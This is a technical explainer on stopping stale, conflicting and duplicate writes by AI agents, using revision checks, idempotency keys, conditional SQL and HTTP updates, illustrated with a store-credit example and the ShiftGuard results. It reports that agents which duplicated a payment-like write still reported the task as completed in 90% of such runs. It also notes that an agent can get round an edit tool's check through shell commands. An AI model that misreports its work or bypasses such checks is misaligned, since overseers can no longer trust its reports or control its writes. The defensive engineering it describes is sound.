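# Preventing stale, conflicting and duplicate writes by AI agents: revision checks, idempotency keys and queued application

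## How an AI agent's write can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that acts on other computer systems by calling tools, which may look up an order, edit a file, send an email or charge a card. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them take actions. Here the word also covers the runtime, the software around the model that executes the tool calls and can add its own checks (some papers call it the harness). A write is any tool call that changes something outside the model, such as a record, a file, a payment or a permission.

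People, other programs and other agents often change the same records while an agent is working, and networks lose or delay messages. Designers of databases and distributed systems (programs that cooperate across several machines) have dealt with both problems for decades. Their remedies also work for agents, though less smoothly, because agents are much slower than the programs they were designed for and follow instructions less reliably.

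### From reading to writing

An agent works in a loop. The model produces a tool call, and the runtime executes it and appends the result to the context, which is the text the model sees at every step. The model plans its next call from that text, and eventually one of the calls is a write. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *CoAgent* that tool calls are the agent's only channel to the outside. A value the agent has read stays unchanged in the context, and the model keeps treating it as current until the runtime fetches it again or sends notice of a change.

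*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates this with an example shop. A coding agent read a configuration file that set the free shipping threshold at 100. The threshold then changed to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent incorrectly answered no.

An agent's mistaken read is easy to correct because it exists only in a conversation. A program can delete it from the agent's history and lose nothing, but editing the history does not undo a change to a record. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) bases its system on this difference.

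Agents risk making stale writes because time passes between the read and the write. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the problem a temporal asymmetry: the model thinks for seconds or minutes, while the tools execute in milliseconds. A database transaction, a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit, also typically takes milliseconds. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between one read and one write. The gap can be shorter, because a single stretch of work may contain many reads and writes, or longer, because a value from an earlier stretch can still be in the context.

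The longer the gap between an agent's read and its write, the more likely the record is to change in between. Suppose other people and programs change a record at random moments, six times an hour on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of *g* hours is 1 − e^(−6*g*). That is about 1 in 60,000 for a gap of 10 milliseconds, 7% for 45 seconds and 99% for 45 minutes.

### Order 4412

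The example used throughout is a shop that stores its orders in a database and gives each order a revision, a number that goes up whenever the order changes. Other systems call this a version or ETag. Order 4412 is at revision 17. An AI customer-service agent reads it, sees that nobody has compensated the customer, and decides to grant an $80 store credit. The agent's tool adds one credit to the order and leaves the rest of the record alone. Four things can then happen.

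| Case | Event | What the agent's side can observe | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the agent writes, a colleague adds a harmless note | Revision 18 instead of 17 | Grant the credit |
| B | Before the agent writes, a colleague grants the $80 credit | Revision 18 instead of 17 | Grant nothing more |
| C | The agent's write succeeds, but the reply is lost | A timeout | Do not repeat the write |
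| D | The agent's request times out, then takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | A timeout | Do not add a second credit |

The revision number alone is not enough to distinguish A from B, nor is the timeout alone enough to distinguish C from D. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair much like A and B. An agent has read a data snapshot at version 17 and plans to promote it (put it into use). Either a routine audit entry or a failed validation would move the snapshot to version 18, but only the failed validation would make the promotion unsafe.

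### Stale writes

A stale write is one that suited the data when the agent read it and no longer suits the data when it takes effect. Case B unfolds like this:

- **0 seconds:** the agent reads order 4412 at revision 17, with no credit.
- **20 seconds:** a colleague grants $80. The order moves to revision 18.
- **45 seconds:** the agent grants $80, and the customer has $160.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines a stale action exactly. Let *v*(*a*, *s*) equal 1 if action *a* is valid on screen *s*, and 0 if it is not. The agent chooses *a* from the screen *o* that it observed, but the action takes effect on a later screen *s′*. The action is stale when *v*(*a*, *o*) > *v*(*a*, *s′*), meaning it was valid on *o* but is invalid on *s′*. The definition fits order 4412 if "screen" is replaced with "record". It excludes case A,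 where the agent's information is old but the credit is still right, and any credit that was a mistake from the start.

Security researchers call the gap between checking something and acting on it "time of check to time of use". An attacker can exploit this gap, for instance by swapping a configuration file after the agent has approved it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) uses 66 user tasks to measure how exposed agents are.

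Writes can also go wrong without an attacker. Lyu and colleagues recorded an accident on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together. A repair agent had to find every service running a faulty software image and restore the good one. A release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services, called geo. The repair agent listed the cluster and found three services to fix. At 4.5 seconds the release agent read which image geo was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy from that faulty image. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services it had found. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was still on the faulty image, ready to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up on the good image.

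In this case, the repair agent's list was out of date. The release agent had not modified the three services on it, so comparing their revisions would have found no change. The repair agent's final check did list the new copy, but the agent judged it to be outside the incident.

### Lost updates

In a lost update, one writer silently erases another's change. Yang and colleagues describe it with two agents that edit different parts of one file, utils.py:

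1. Both agents read the same version of the file.
2. One agent fixes a bug in one function and saves the file.
3. The other agent speeds up a different function and saves its own copy of the file, which still contains the bug.

The bug fix is gone, and neither agent has seen an error. The second agent's improvement was good, but the agent also wrote back its old copy of everything else, which overwrote the fix. Whether an update can be lost this way therefore depends on how much of the item a write replaces. If the credit tool for order 4412 saved the whole order as the agent had read it, case A would no longer be harmless, because the write would erase the colleague's note.

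Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for running several coding agents side by side, warns that two agents editing the same file leads to overwrites, and advises giving each agent its own set of files. In the LangChain forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?*, a developer reports running five Claude Code agents on one repository and losing about 24% of the intended changes. The developer is building a product to prevent this and describes a single informal test, so the percentage is weak evidence of how much work is usually lost. The more useful detail is that the build still passed even though one agent's login routes were gone.

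### Duplicate writes

A duplicate write happens when an agent retries an action that has already succeeded or is still in transit. It starts when the agent gets a timeout or an error and cannot tell whether the write took effect. According to Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a timeout may mean that the service never executed the request, that it executed the request but the reply was lost, or that the request is still in transit. The agent receives the same message in each case. If the write is a payment, retrying may pay twice, and giving up may leave the customer with nothing.

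In case C a careful agent can find out. It makes a read-back, a query to see whether the write took effect, finds the credit on the order and stops. Case D defeats the same precaution:

- **0 seconds:** the agent sends the request for an $80 credit.
- **30 seconds:** the runtime stops waiting and reports a timeout.
- **35 seconds:** the agent reads the order back. It is still at revision 17, with no credit.
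- **40 seconds:** the agent sends the request again, and this time it succeeds.
- **90 seconds:** the first request takes effect, and the customer has $160.

The term for that last event is a late commit, a write that takes effect after the sender has stopped waiting for it.

Some writes can be repeated without changing the result. Lyu and colleagues point out that setting a configuration value twice has the same effect as setting it once, while creating an entry twice makes two entries. Repeating a store credit, payment or email usually creates a second one too.

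### The controls in brief

A revision check applies a write only if the item still has the revision that the agent read. It correctly refuses the credit in case B, but it also refuses the credit in case A, which is a false block (the refusal of a write that would have been safe). An idempotency key identifies one intended action. If every attempt carries the same key, a credit service that supports keys grants the $80 only once in cases C and D, but the key has no effect on a colleague's separate credit in case B. An applier is an ordinary program, not a model, and only it has the right to grant credits. It receives the agent's request as a proposal (a change stored as data and not yet applied) and runs the checks in all four cases, whether or not the model would have run them.

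Checks can themselves break down. A system that fails closed makes no change whenever a check fails, cannot run or gives no clear answer. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) put small programs called gates in front of an agent's tools to inspect each proposed write. If a gate crashes, the write still goes ahead, so that a bug in the gate does not block legitimate work. Either choice is defensible for an $80 credit, but failing closed looks much safer for deleting a customer's account.

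### Why a careful prompt is not a check

A prompt can tell the model to make sure the order has not changed and never to grant a credit twice. This may well help, but the write still goes through if the model doesn't follow the instruction. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules of this kind a "Pretty Please" request, useful as guidance but no substitute for enforcement. An enforced check is code on the path to the data that blocks any write that fails it. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* makes a similar distinction for Claude Code, where hooks are commands that run every time at fixed points and don't depend on the model choosing to run them.

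Developers often rely on instructions in the prompt without checking that the model followed them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found that code enforced 78% of all constraints on model calls in the agentic systems it examined. But for 67% of constraints at the prompt stage, the program asked the model to comply and never verified that it did. The systems left 268 constraints to the prompt that code could have checked, such as limits on the length of a list. Few of these examples involve writes, but they show the same habit of relying on unchecked instructions.

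Models sometimes break rules they have been given. Reddy and colleagues used a simulated airline help desk where the policy was written in a document and the tools executed any well-formed request, even if the policy forbade it. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool error. Gates meant to block forbidden requests still stopped the stronger gpt-5.2 in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those blocks may have been mistaken, since an audit found that one of the four gates was right only 5% of the time.

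A model that follows instructions more reliably would help only up to a point, because it can still lack information it needs. In case B, nothing in the context mentions the colleague's credit. The agent can reread the order just before writing, but the order can still change in the short time between that read and the write. Lilienthal and Hong combined prompt rewriting with two technical measures, and this reduced vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

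Li's experiments separate the two problems most clearly. He told agents to perform every action exactly once. When only the reply was lost (case C), the frontier models duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Without the instruction, the weaker and faster models duplicated writes markedly more often, while the strongest were unaffected. When the request was still in transit (case D), the same frontier models, given the same instruction, duplicated the write in 56% of runs. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent still reported the task as completed.

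## Checking the revision before writing

A revision check lets an agent take its time over a decision without blocking others from the data. The method comes from databases, where it is called optimistic concurrency control. Around 1980, most database systems relied on locks, which kept other programs out of a record until the program changing it had finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed dropping the locks, letting every program go ahead, and checking for conflicts only at the end.

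They argued that conflicts are usually rare. If two programs work at the same rate, each on one of *n* equally popular records at a time, they need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions. For a shop with 10,000 open orders, that is about once in 10,000 transactions. A lock also does the most harm when its holder has to wait for something slow, which was a disk in 1981 and is a language model for an agent. A lock on order 4412 would keep the colleague out for the 45 seconds the agent spends thinking.

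### Read, validate, write

Kung and Robinson divide a transaction into three phases:

1. **Read.** The program reads whatever it needs without restriction. It makes its changes on private copies that nobody else can see.
2. **Validate.** The system checks whether anyone has meanwhile changed what the program read.
3. **Write.** If the check passes, the private copies become the shared data. If it fails, the program discards them and starts again.

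For an agent, the read phase includes all of the model's thinking, and only the other two phases need exclusive access to the data.

The simplest version of the validation test uses a counter that goes up by one each time a transaction completes. For each completed transaction *t*, the system keeps *W*(*t*), the set of items that *t* wrote. For a new transaction, the system records the counter's value at the start, *s*, its value when the transaction has finished reading, *f*, and the set of items the transaction read, *R*. The transaction passes only if *R* shares no item with *W*(*t*) for any *t* from *s* + 1 to *f*. In case B, suppose the counter is at 900 when the agent reads order 4412. The colleague's credit becomes transaction 901. The agent's transaction fails because order 4412 is in both *W*(901) and the agent's *R*.

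This test covers everything the transaction read, whereas most revision checks in use today cover only the item the transaction is about to write. In the Kubernetes accident that Lyu and colleagues recorded, the release agent added to the list of services after the repair agent read it. A test that included the list would have made the repair agent start again. Kung and Robinson also count returning a query result as a write, so an agent would have to validate before telling a customer about the free shipping threshold.

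Kung and Robinson's system can store only a limited number of past write sets, so a transaction fails automatically if its read phase outlasts them. They assumed that such long transactions would be very rare, but for agents they are normal. A revision number on each record avoids this problem because the system compares two numbers and needs no history, however long ago the agent read the record. A slow transaction on a busy record may still fail repeatedly. Kung and Robinson's remedy is to run it once more while blocking all other writes to the database, which is tolerable for milliseconds but hardly for as long as an agent may take.

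### Order 4412 in SQL

SQL is the language in which programs send instructions to most databases. Suppose the shop's table of orders has a column for the credit and a column for the revision. The agent's tool, having read revision 17, sends this:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET credit = credit + 80,
    revision = 18
WHERE id = 4412
  AND revision = 17;
```

The last two lines select the rows to change. If nobody has changed the order, one row matches, and the database adds the $80, raises the revision to 18 and reports one row changed. In case B, the colleague's credit has raised the revision to 18 by the time the agent's statement arrives. No row has both the number 4412 and revision 17, so the database changes nothing and reports zero rows changed, and the customer gets only one $80 credit. In case A, the colleague's note also raises the revision, which causes a false block.

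SQL does not treat an update that matches zero rows as an error, because the statement itself ran correctly. A tool that checks only for errors would therefore tell the model that the credit had gone through, so the tool has to read the row count and report a conflict when it is zero.

Zero updated rows can also mean that someone has deleted the order, or that the agent's own earlier attempt succeeded. In case C, the first attempt raised the revision to 18 before its reply got lost, so a second attempt that still carries 17 changes nothing. In case D, the second attempt raises the revision, so the delayed first attempt no longer matches when it arrives at 90 seconds. In both cases, the revision check prevents a double credit without an idempotency key, but only because the credit and the revision are in the same row and every attempt carries the original 17. The check can't prevent a duplicate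 email or card payment in this way, because neither has such a row.

### Why comparing and writing must be one step

The check is reliable only if nothing can happen between the comparison and the write. It is easy to get this wrong. UptimeSignal's *412 Precondition Failed*, a short web guide, prints sample server code that loads a document, compares its revision with the one the client sent, and then saves the document in a separate operation. With order 4412, two requests could pass that code together:

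1. The agent's request loads the order at revision 17, and the numbers match.
2. The colleague's request loads the order at revision 17, and the numbers match.
3. The colleague's request saves an $80 credit.
4. The agent's request saves its own change on top.

Both requests passed the check, and one of them should have failed. The SQL statement above avoids this because the database compares and changes the row in one indivisible operation, called compare-and-set or compare-and-swap. If two such statements arrive together, the second waits for the first. In its default mode, the PostgreSQL database then tests the second statement's condition against the updated row and finds revision 18. Kung and Robinson achieve the same by putting validation and writing into a critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction at a time can enter.

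An agent that rereads the order and then sends an unconditional write reduces the risk of missing a change but doesn't eliminate it. If an order changes six times an hour, the chance that a change falls between the read and the write is about 1 in 350 for a gap of 1.7 seconds and about 1 in 8,600 for a gap of 0.07 seconds. Those risks may be acceptable for a store credit, but they add up over many writes, and an attacker can time a change to fall in the gap.

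Both gap lengths come from Lilienthal and Hong, who tried to protect agents by such means. Their tasks come from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office work. They left out tasks with a single tool call, since these have no gap, and examined the remaining 66 by hand. In 56 of them, an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. They then tried three defences, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

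- **Prompt rewriting** rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring** uses a list of risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o compiled from the tool descriptions, and halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. This caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference solutions, but only 14% in the plans that the agent itself produced.
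- **Tool fusing** joins a reading tool and a writing tool into one, so that the model does not think in between. In the Slack tasks this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences together, the share of vulnerable runs fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three of the 66 tasks, which is weak evidence of any benefit. Lilienthal and Hong also labelled runs by whether a change could do harm, and did not measure how often one did. The reduction in the gap is much clearer. But a fused tool still makes two calls in succession, and it suits only tasks in which the model can write without first considering what it has read. None of the three defences was a revision check, which would let the model think for as long as it needs and still detect a change made in the meantime.

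### The same check in other systems

Web services have a standard form of the check. HTTP, the protocol of the web, lets a server label each reply with an ETag, a short text that identifies the version it has sent. A client that wants to change the item sends the tag back in a header called If-Match. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) edited the current HTTP standard, which covers both. For order 4412 the request might look like this:

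```http
PATCH /orders/4412 HTTP/1.1
If-Match: "17"
Content-Type: application/json

{"add_credit": 80}
```

If the order is already at revision 18, the server replies with status code 412, Precondition Failed, and changes nothing. If a request contains no condition, the server can reply with 428, Precondition Required. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced this code so that servers could require conditional requests and so avoid lost updates. NHS Wales' API standard, *Concurrency control*, requires servers to return 428 if the client leaves out If-Match and 412 if the tag is out of date.

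If a request has an asterisk in place of the tag, the server checks only that the item exists, as http.dev's *If-Match* explains. That check would pass in case B and let the second credit through.

Many servers are less strict than the Welsh standard. Nottingham and Fielding warn that 428 is optional and that clients cannot rely on it to prevent lost updates. A server may also ignore If-Match. In a February 2025 message to the HTTP working group's mailing list, Strauss quotes a debate on this point in which one participant compared conditional headers to an imaginary "If-YouFeelLikeIt" header. A developer can check whether a service enforces If-Match by sending an update with an outdated tag to a test record. If the reply is anything but 412, the service does not offer the protection.

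Other systems use the same check under different names. Kubernetes gives every object a resourceVersion. DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, lets a program attach a condition to a write, such as requiring a certain revision. Some coding agents have a file-editing tool that compares the file on disk with the copy the agent last read.

| System | Where the revision is | Reply when it is out of date | If the write carries no revision |
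|---|---|---|---|
| SQL database | A column that the developer adds | Zero rows changed | The database applies the write |
| HTTP service | The ETag | 412 | The server applies the write or replies 428 |
| Kubernetes | The object's resourceVersion | 409, Conflict | For most built-in kinds of object, the server applies the write |
| DynamoDB | An attribute that the developer adds | A failed-condition error | The database applies the write |
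| Claude Code's edit tool | The runtime's record of the last read | An error asking the agent to read the file again | The tool refuses to edit a file that the agent has not read |

In the first four systems, a write that omits the revision usually goes through unchecked. The editing tool is stricter, but an agent can bypass it by changing the file with a shell command. Ordinary file systems also have no operation that replaces a file only if its contents are unchanged, so another process can still change the file in the brief gap between the tool's comparison and its write.

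### Agentic State Transfer

One order often appears at several web addresses, each with its own ETag. A shop might show order 4412 to staff as a web page and to programs as structured data. An agent that has read the page cannot use the page's ETag to protect a write to the data address. Jurkovikj (2026) proposes rules for this situation in *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The July 2026 version expires in January 2027 and is not an official standard.

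The draft offers two ways to protect the write. In the simpler one, the server chooses a single address that shows the complete state of the order, and clients send all protected changes there with that address's ETag in If-Match. This needs nothing beyond existing HTTP. The other way adds a second tag, Semantic-ETag, which is the same at every address that shows the same underlying state. The agent could get this tag when it reads the web page, then send it in a new header, If-Semantic-Match, when it writes to the data address. A server that does not know the new header may ignore it and apply the write unprotected, so the draft forbids clients to rely on the header unless the server has announced support for it at that address and for that type of request.

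Several of the draft's rules apply to revision checks in general:

- The comparison and the change must be one atomic step for everything that can write to the data, including scheduled jobs and administrators' tools.
- An asterisk does not count as a revision.
- After a 412, the client must not simply put the newest tag into the old request and send it again. It has to look at the current data first. Otherwise an agent in case B could learn from the refusal that the order is at revision 18, resend with 18, and grant the second credit after all.
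- A server that accepts a request now and carries it out later must protect the data up to the moment of the change. It can do this by checking the tag again at that point.

The draft specifies how servers and clients should behave. It is no evidence that services for agents already behave this way.

### Who should keep the revision number

Agents rarely send HTTP requests directly. The model calls a tool such as `grant_credit`, and a wrapper, a small program in the runtime, turns the call into a web request. When the agent reads an order, the reply carries the revision as an ETag in its headers, separate from the order's data. A simple wrapper passes only the data to the model and discards the headers, so it has no revision to put into If-Match when the agent later grants the credit.

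If the server requires a condition, it replies 428 to a request without one, and the developer soon finds the mistake. Otherwise, the server applies the credit even if the order has changed in the meantime. Although the interface supports revision checks, this agent's writes are last-write-wins, meaning that a later write takes effect even if the writer has not seen an earlier change.

Some wrappers might satisfy a strict server by fetching the order immediately before the write and copying the new ETag into the request, which defeats the purpose of the check. In case B, the wrapper would fetch revision 18, send 18, and receive a success, even though the model based its decision on revision 17. The check would catch only changes made between the wrapper's fetch and its write. Jurkovikj requires the client to hold the tag of the state it based its change on.

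Another option is to show the revision to the model and have it repeat the number in its tool call. The model may copy the number wrongly, take it from another order, or pick up the current number from an error message and try again. Researchers have measured stale writes getting through in this way. It is safer for the runtime to record the revision at the read and attach it to the write itself:

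```python
seen = {}  # order number -> ETag of the copy shown to the model

def read_order(order_id):
    reply = shop.get(f"/orders/{order_id}")
    reply.raise_for_status()
    seen[order_id] = reply.headers["ETag"]
    return reply.json()

def grant_credit(order_id, amount):
    if order_id not in seen:
        return "Refused: read the order first."
    reply = shop.patch(f"/orders/{order_id}",
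                       headers={"If-Match": seen[order_id]},
                       json={"add_credit": amount})
    if reply.status_code == 412:
        return "Refused: the order has changed since you read it."
    reply.raise_for_status()
    seen[order_id] = reply.headers["ETag"]
    return "Credit granted."
```

The model never handles the revision number, so it cannot get it wrong. After a successful write, the wrapper stores the new ETag if the server sends one. Otherwise, the agent's own change would cause its next write to be rejected. Storing the tag is safe because the write succeeds only if nobody else has changed the order.

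The recorded revision has to match the one in the model's context when it produced the write call. Many models can issue several tool calls at once. If a model issues calls to read order 4412 and to credit it in the same step, it produces the credit call without the result of the read. The code above would store the new tag and attach it to a credit based on old data. The runtime should set the revision for each write when the model produces the call, and not update it afterward. For the same reason, a read by one agent should not update the revision recorded for another.

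### A store for agents that design buildings

*A Building as a Repository* (Kuklev, 2026) describes KIR, a system built for agents that relies on compare-and-swap. Agents write a building as a program, and KIR translates it into commands for Revit, a building design application. Each project has a database file containing every saved version and a pointer, the head, to the latest one. To save a new version, the caller specifies the version it expects to find at the head. A single conditional update moves the head only if it still points to that version. Otherwise, the store reports a StoreConflict.

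KIR has a separate error, StoreCommitUnknown, for a save whose acknowledgement fails. The program can then resend the identical version. KIR names each version with a hash computed from its contents, so the store identifies the resent version and leaves the head unchanged.

Kuklev tested the store by saving two versions and then attempting an outdated save. The store rejected the save and reported the current head. It also rejected a proposed change that specified the wrong expected head. The test ran on the store directly, without Revit, so it confirms that the mechanism works but not how often agents would conflict. Because the whole building has one head, agents working on different floors would often conflict, so KIR merges proposed changes that do not overlap.

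The protection is weaker once the commands reach Revit. Before writing, the generated code checks that the right document is open and that the elements it refers to still exist. These checks stop the write if somebody has deleted a wall, but not if somebody has only moved it.

### What a revision check misses

**Values that change and change back.** Suppose the colleague grants the $80 credit, then reverses it because the customer prefers a refund, which is recorded in a separate table. The order's contents are now the same as before, but a revision counter has gone from 17 to 19, so the check rejects the agent's credit. If the server instead computes the ETag as a hash of the contents, the old tag is valid again, the agent's credit goes through, and the customer gets both the credit and the refund. A counter is safer, provided it never repeats a number. If the shop restores an old backup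 and the counter reuses numbers, two different states of the order can both be revision 17.

**Writers that bypass the check.** A revision check works only if everyone who writes to the data uses it. If the colleague's credit comes from an old script that doesn't raise the revision, the order stays at 17 and the agent's check passes even though the order has changed. If the script raises the revision but doesn't check it, the agent's check works, but the script may overwrite the agent's changes. A database trigger, a rule that the database runs on every change, can raise the revision no matter who is writing. To enforce the check as well, the shop has to block every route to the data that skips it, which is difficult when agents can run their own code. Kuklev reports that in the product that contains KIR, 74% of 407 logged tool calls consisted of freely generated program code.

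**Bulk operations.** An agent may decide to credit all 200 customers whose parcels are late. A single statement that selects every late order can't be checked against a single revision, and it would also credit orders that became late after the agent looked. The tool can instead send the list of 200 orders with the revision of each, and apply the credits in one transaction. If only 197 rows match, it can cancel the whole transaction or report the three that failed. Not every bulk operation allows this. DynamoDB's ordinary batch writes don't accept conditions on individual items, but its transactions do.

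**Actions that depend on several items.** Suppose the shop allows one credit per customer, and a customer has two late orders, 4412 and 4413. Two agents each read both orders and find no credit. One agent credits 4412 and the other credits 4413. The order each agent credits hasn't changed since that agent read it, so both revision checks pass and the customer gets $160. Kung and Robinson's validation would catch this, because each agent has read the order that the other changes. The shop can also prevent it by checking both orders' revisions in one transaction that keeps both orders from changing until it finishes. Or it could keep one revision for the customer's whole account and raise it with every credit. Jurkovikj similarly requires a revision to cover all data whose change could make the write wrong. Neither solution works when some of the data is in another company's system, such as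 a payment processor's, because the shop's database cannot include it in a transaction.

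## Checking the facts an action depends on

Cases A and B both move order 4412 to revision 18, so a revision check blocks the agent's credit in both, although only case B makes the credit wrong. A condition check can distinguish the cases because it tests the facts behind the decision rather than the revision.

Suppose the agent is granting the $80 because the parcel was late. The credit is then right as long as the order is still marked late and has no credit yet. The credit tool can put both facts into its SQL statement:

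```sql
UPDATE orders
SET credit = credit + 80,
    revision = revision + 1
WHERE id = 4412
  AND late = true
  AND credit = 0;
```

In case A the order still has no credit, so the row matches and the database adds the $80. In case B the credit column already contains 80, so no row matches and the customer gets only one credit. The database tests the condition and writes in one step, as it does for a revision check. The statement also prevents a double credit in cases C and D, because whichever attempt arrives first makes `credit = 0` false for the other.

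The developer writes the conditions into the tool, and the model only calls `grant_credit`. Each action needs its own list of conditions. A change of delivery address, for instance, depends on whether the parcel has left the warehouse, not on any store credit. Writing these lists is more work than adding one revision column for every action, and any of them may be incomplete.

### The ShiftGuard experiment

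Zheng and colleagues built a test suite called ShiftGuard to measure what a condition check gains over a revision check and what it misses. Their paper, which appeared in September 2026, reported results from a simulator, and a later version added tests on a PostgreSQL database.

The suite has sixteen operations on computing infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, putting a data snapshot into use, deleting an unused file and revoking an expired role. Each has a short list of conditions. For example, an agent may restart a job only if the job's status is still "failed", policy allows the restart, the job's data are intact and nobody has restarted it already.

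A second program changes the data between the agent's read and its write. The changes come in pairs, in which one breaks a condition that the action depends on and the other is harmless. Most of the harmless changes update the row the agent wants to write to, for example in an audit field, and so raise its revision. The rest only add a monitoring note to another table.

Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on two sets of requests. One set was scripted and always specified the right action. The other contained 3,456 proposals from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. The researchers saved each proposal and replayed it unchanged against every guard, so any difference in the results came from the guards. In the scripted runs, the second program made its change at the worst moment, immediately before the guarded write or, if a guard checks and writes separately, between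 the check and the write. A separate checker then read the database's log and compared every write with its own list of requirements.

Each guard received 3,520 scripted requests, and the percentages are shares of that total:

| Guard | What it tests | Unsafe writes | False blocks | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct write | Nothing | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global counter | That nothing in the whole system has changed | 0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
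| Revision check | That the item has the revision the runtime recorded | 0% | 36.4% | 38.1% |
| Condition check | The declared facts | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Serializable transaction | The declared facts, read and written in one transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The database guarantees that serializable transactions will have the same result as if they had run one at a time. If it cannot guarantee this for a transaction, it cancels that transaction with an error, and the program has to run it again.

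The scripted requests included 1,600 harmless changes. The global counter blocked the agent's write in all of these races, the revision check in 80% and the condition check in none. The revision check blocked 80% because the test was designed so that the harmless change was to the agent's own row in 1,280 races, where the check blocked every write, and elsewhere in the other 320, where it blocked none. In a real system, the revision check's figure depends on how often people make harmless edits to the records that agents write to.

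The guard made no mistakes but scored only 74.4% because of how the checker counted refusals. Refusing is the right response after a harmful change, but it counted as a safe completion only if the data still ended up in the state the agent's write was meant to produce. That happened in 44% of the harmful races, usually because the other program had already done the job. A transaction that locked the row before testing it scored 89.8%, because the harmful change had to wait until the agent's write was finished.

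Speed hardly matters in choosing between these guards, because neither noticeably slows an agent that has been thinking for 45 seconds. The median condition check took 0.19 milliseconds and the median serializable transaction took 0.68 milliseconds. The transaction was slower partly because it had to restart whenever the other program changed the row.

The guards ranked in the same order when the models' proposals were replayed. The condition check completed 73.3% of them safely, compared with 41.7% for the revision check and 34.1% for the global counter. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* reports a similar pattern for human approvals. It presents EffectGuard, which does a trial run of a risky action, asks a person to approve its effect, and checks just before execution that the effect has not grown. Across 1,377 proposals from real models, ordinary approval let an unsafe, broader effect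 through in 7.8% of cases, and EffectGuard in none. Tying the approval to a fixed snapshot of the data was also safe, but it blocked harmless cases.

### Revision numbers supplied by the model

In the replay, Zheng and colleagues tried two forms of the revision check. One compared the row with the revision the runtime had recorded when it served the read, and the other compared it with the revision the model wrote into its proposal. Checking against the runtime's record allowed no unsafe writes, while checking against the model's revision allowed one in 4.9% of decisions.

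All of those unsafe writes came from Phi-4-mini, which gave a different revision number from the one it had read in 43.7% of its proposals. Suppose an agent reads order 4412 at revision 17 but writes 18 into its tool call. In case B, the colleague's credit moves the order to 18, so the numbers match and the second credit goes through. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, made the same mistake in 36.5% of proposals. The Qwen and Gemma models copied the number almost perfectly, and their rate of unsafe writes never exceeded 1.1% in any set of proposals.

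Today's leading models would probably copy a two-digit number more reliably than Phi-4-mini, but the runtime's own record avoids the risk altogether.

The models' confidence could not replace a check either, because it predicted unsafe writes barely better than chance. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands.

### Forced races and ordinary traffic

The scripted races show which changes a guard can miss, but not how often those changes would occur. This distinction matters a lot for a separate pre-check, in which the tool rereads the row, tests the conditions and then writes unconditionally. When the second program always made its change between the test and the write, the unsafe-write rate was 45.5% with or without the pre-check.

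Zheng and colleagues also ran a timed test in which up to sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second at random moments, while agents paused for 0.05 or 0.3 seconds to "think". In the busiest setting, where most changes were harmful, 66% of direct writes were unsafe. With the pre-check, the rate never rose above 0.2% in any setting. The pre-check runs after the agent has finished thinking, so only a fraction of a millisecond passes between its test and its write.

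If a service offers no conditional writes, it is well worth having the tool reread the data just before it writes. This protects much less if the model rereads the data instead, because the model takes another few seconds to process the result before it writes, and the data can change in that time.

In the timed test, false blocks became more common as harmless changes made up more of the traffic. With sixteen programs and the longer pause, the revision check wrongly refused 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, the condition check safely completed 77.8% of attempts, compared with 33.5% for the revision check and 3.5% for the global counter.

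These results come from one local database and sixteen operations. The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, and wrote both the guards and the checker for the same tasks. The small size of the models matters mainly for the 4.9%, since no model took part in the scripted or timed runs.

### Conditions that nobody declared

A condition check protects only against changes its author thought of. Zheng and colleagues tested this by leaving five hazards out of the declared conditions and running each one twenty times. The check let all five through in every run.

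| Change after the agent's read | Where the change is | Revision check | Condition check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer snapshot goes into use | The item's own row | Blocks the write | Lets it through |
| The approval for a role expires | The item's own row | Blocks the write | Lets it through |
| Someone else starts replacing the same credential | The item's own row | Blocks the write | Lets it through |
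| A job starts using a file that the agent will delete | Another table | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| The quota for extra workers runs out | Another table | Lets it through | Lets it through |

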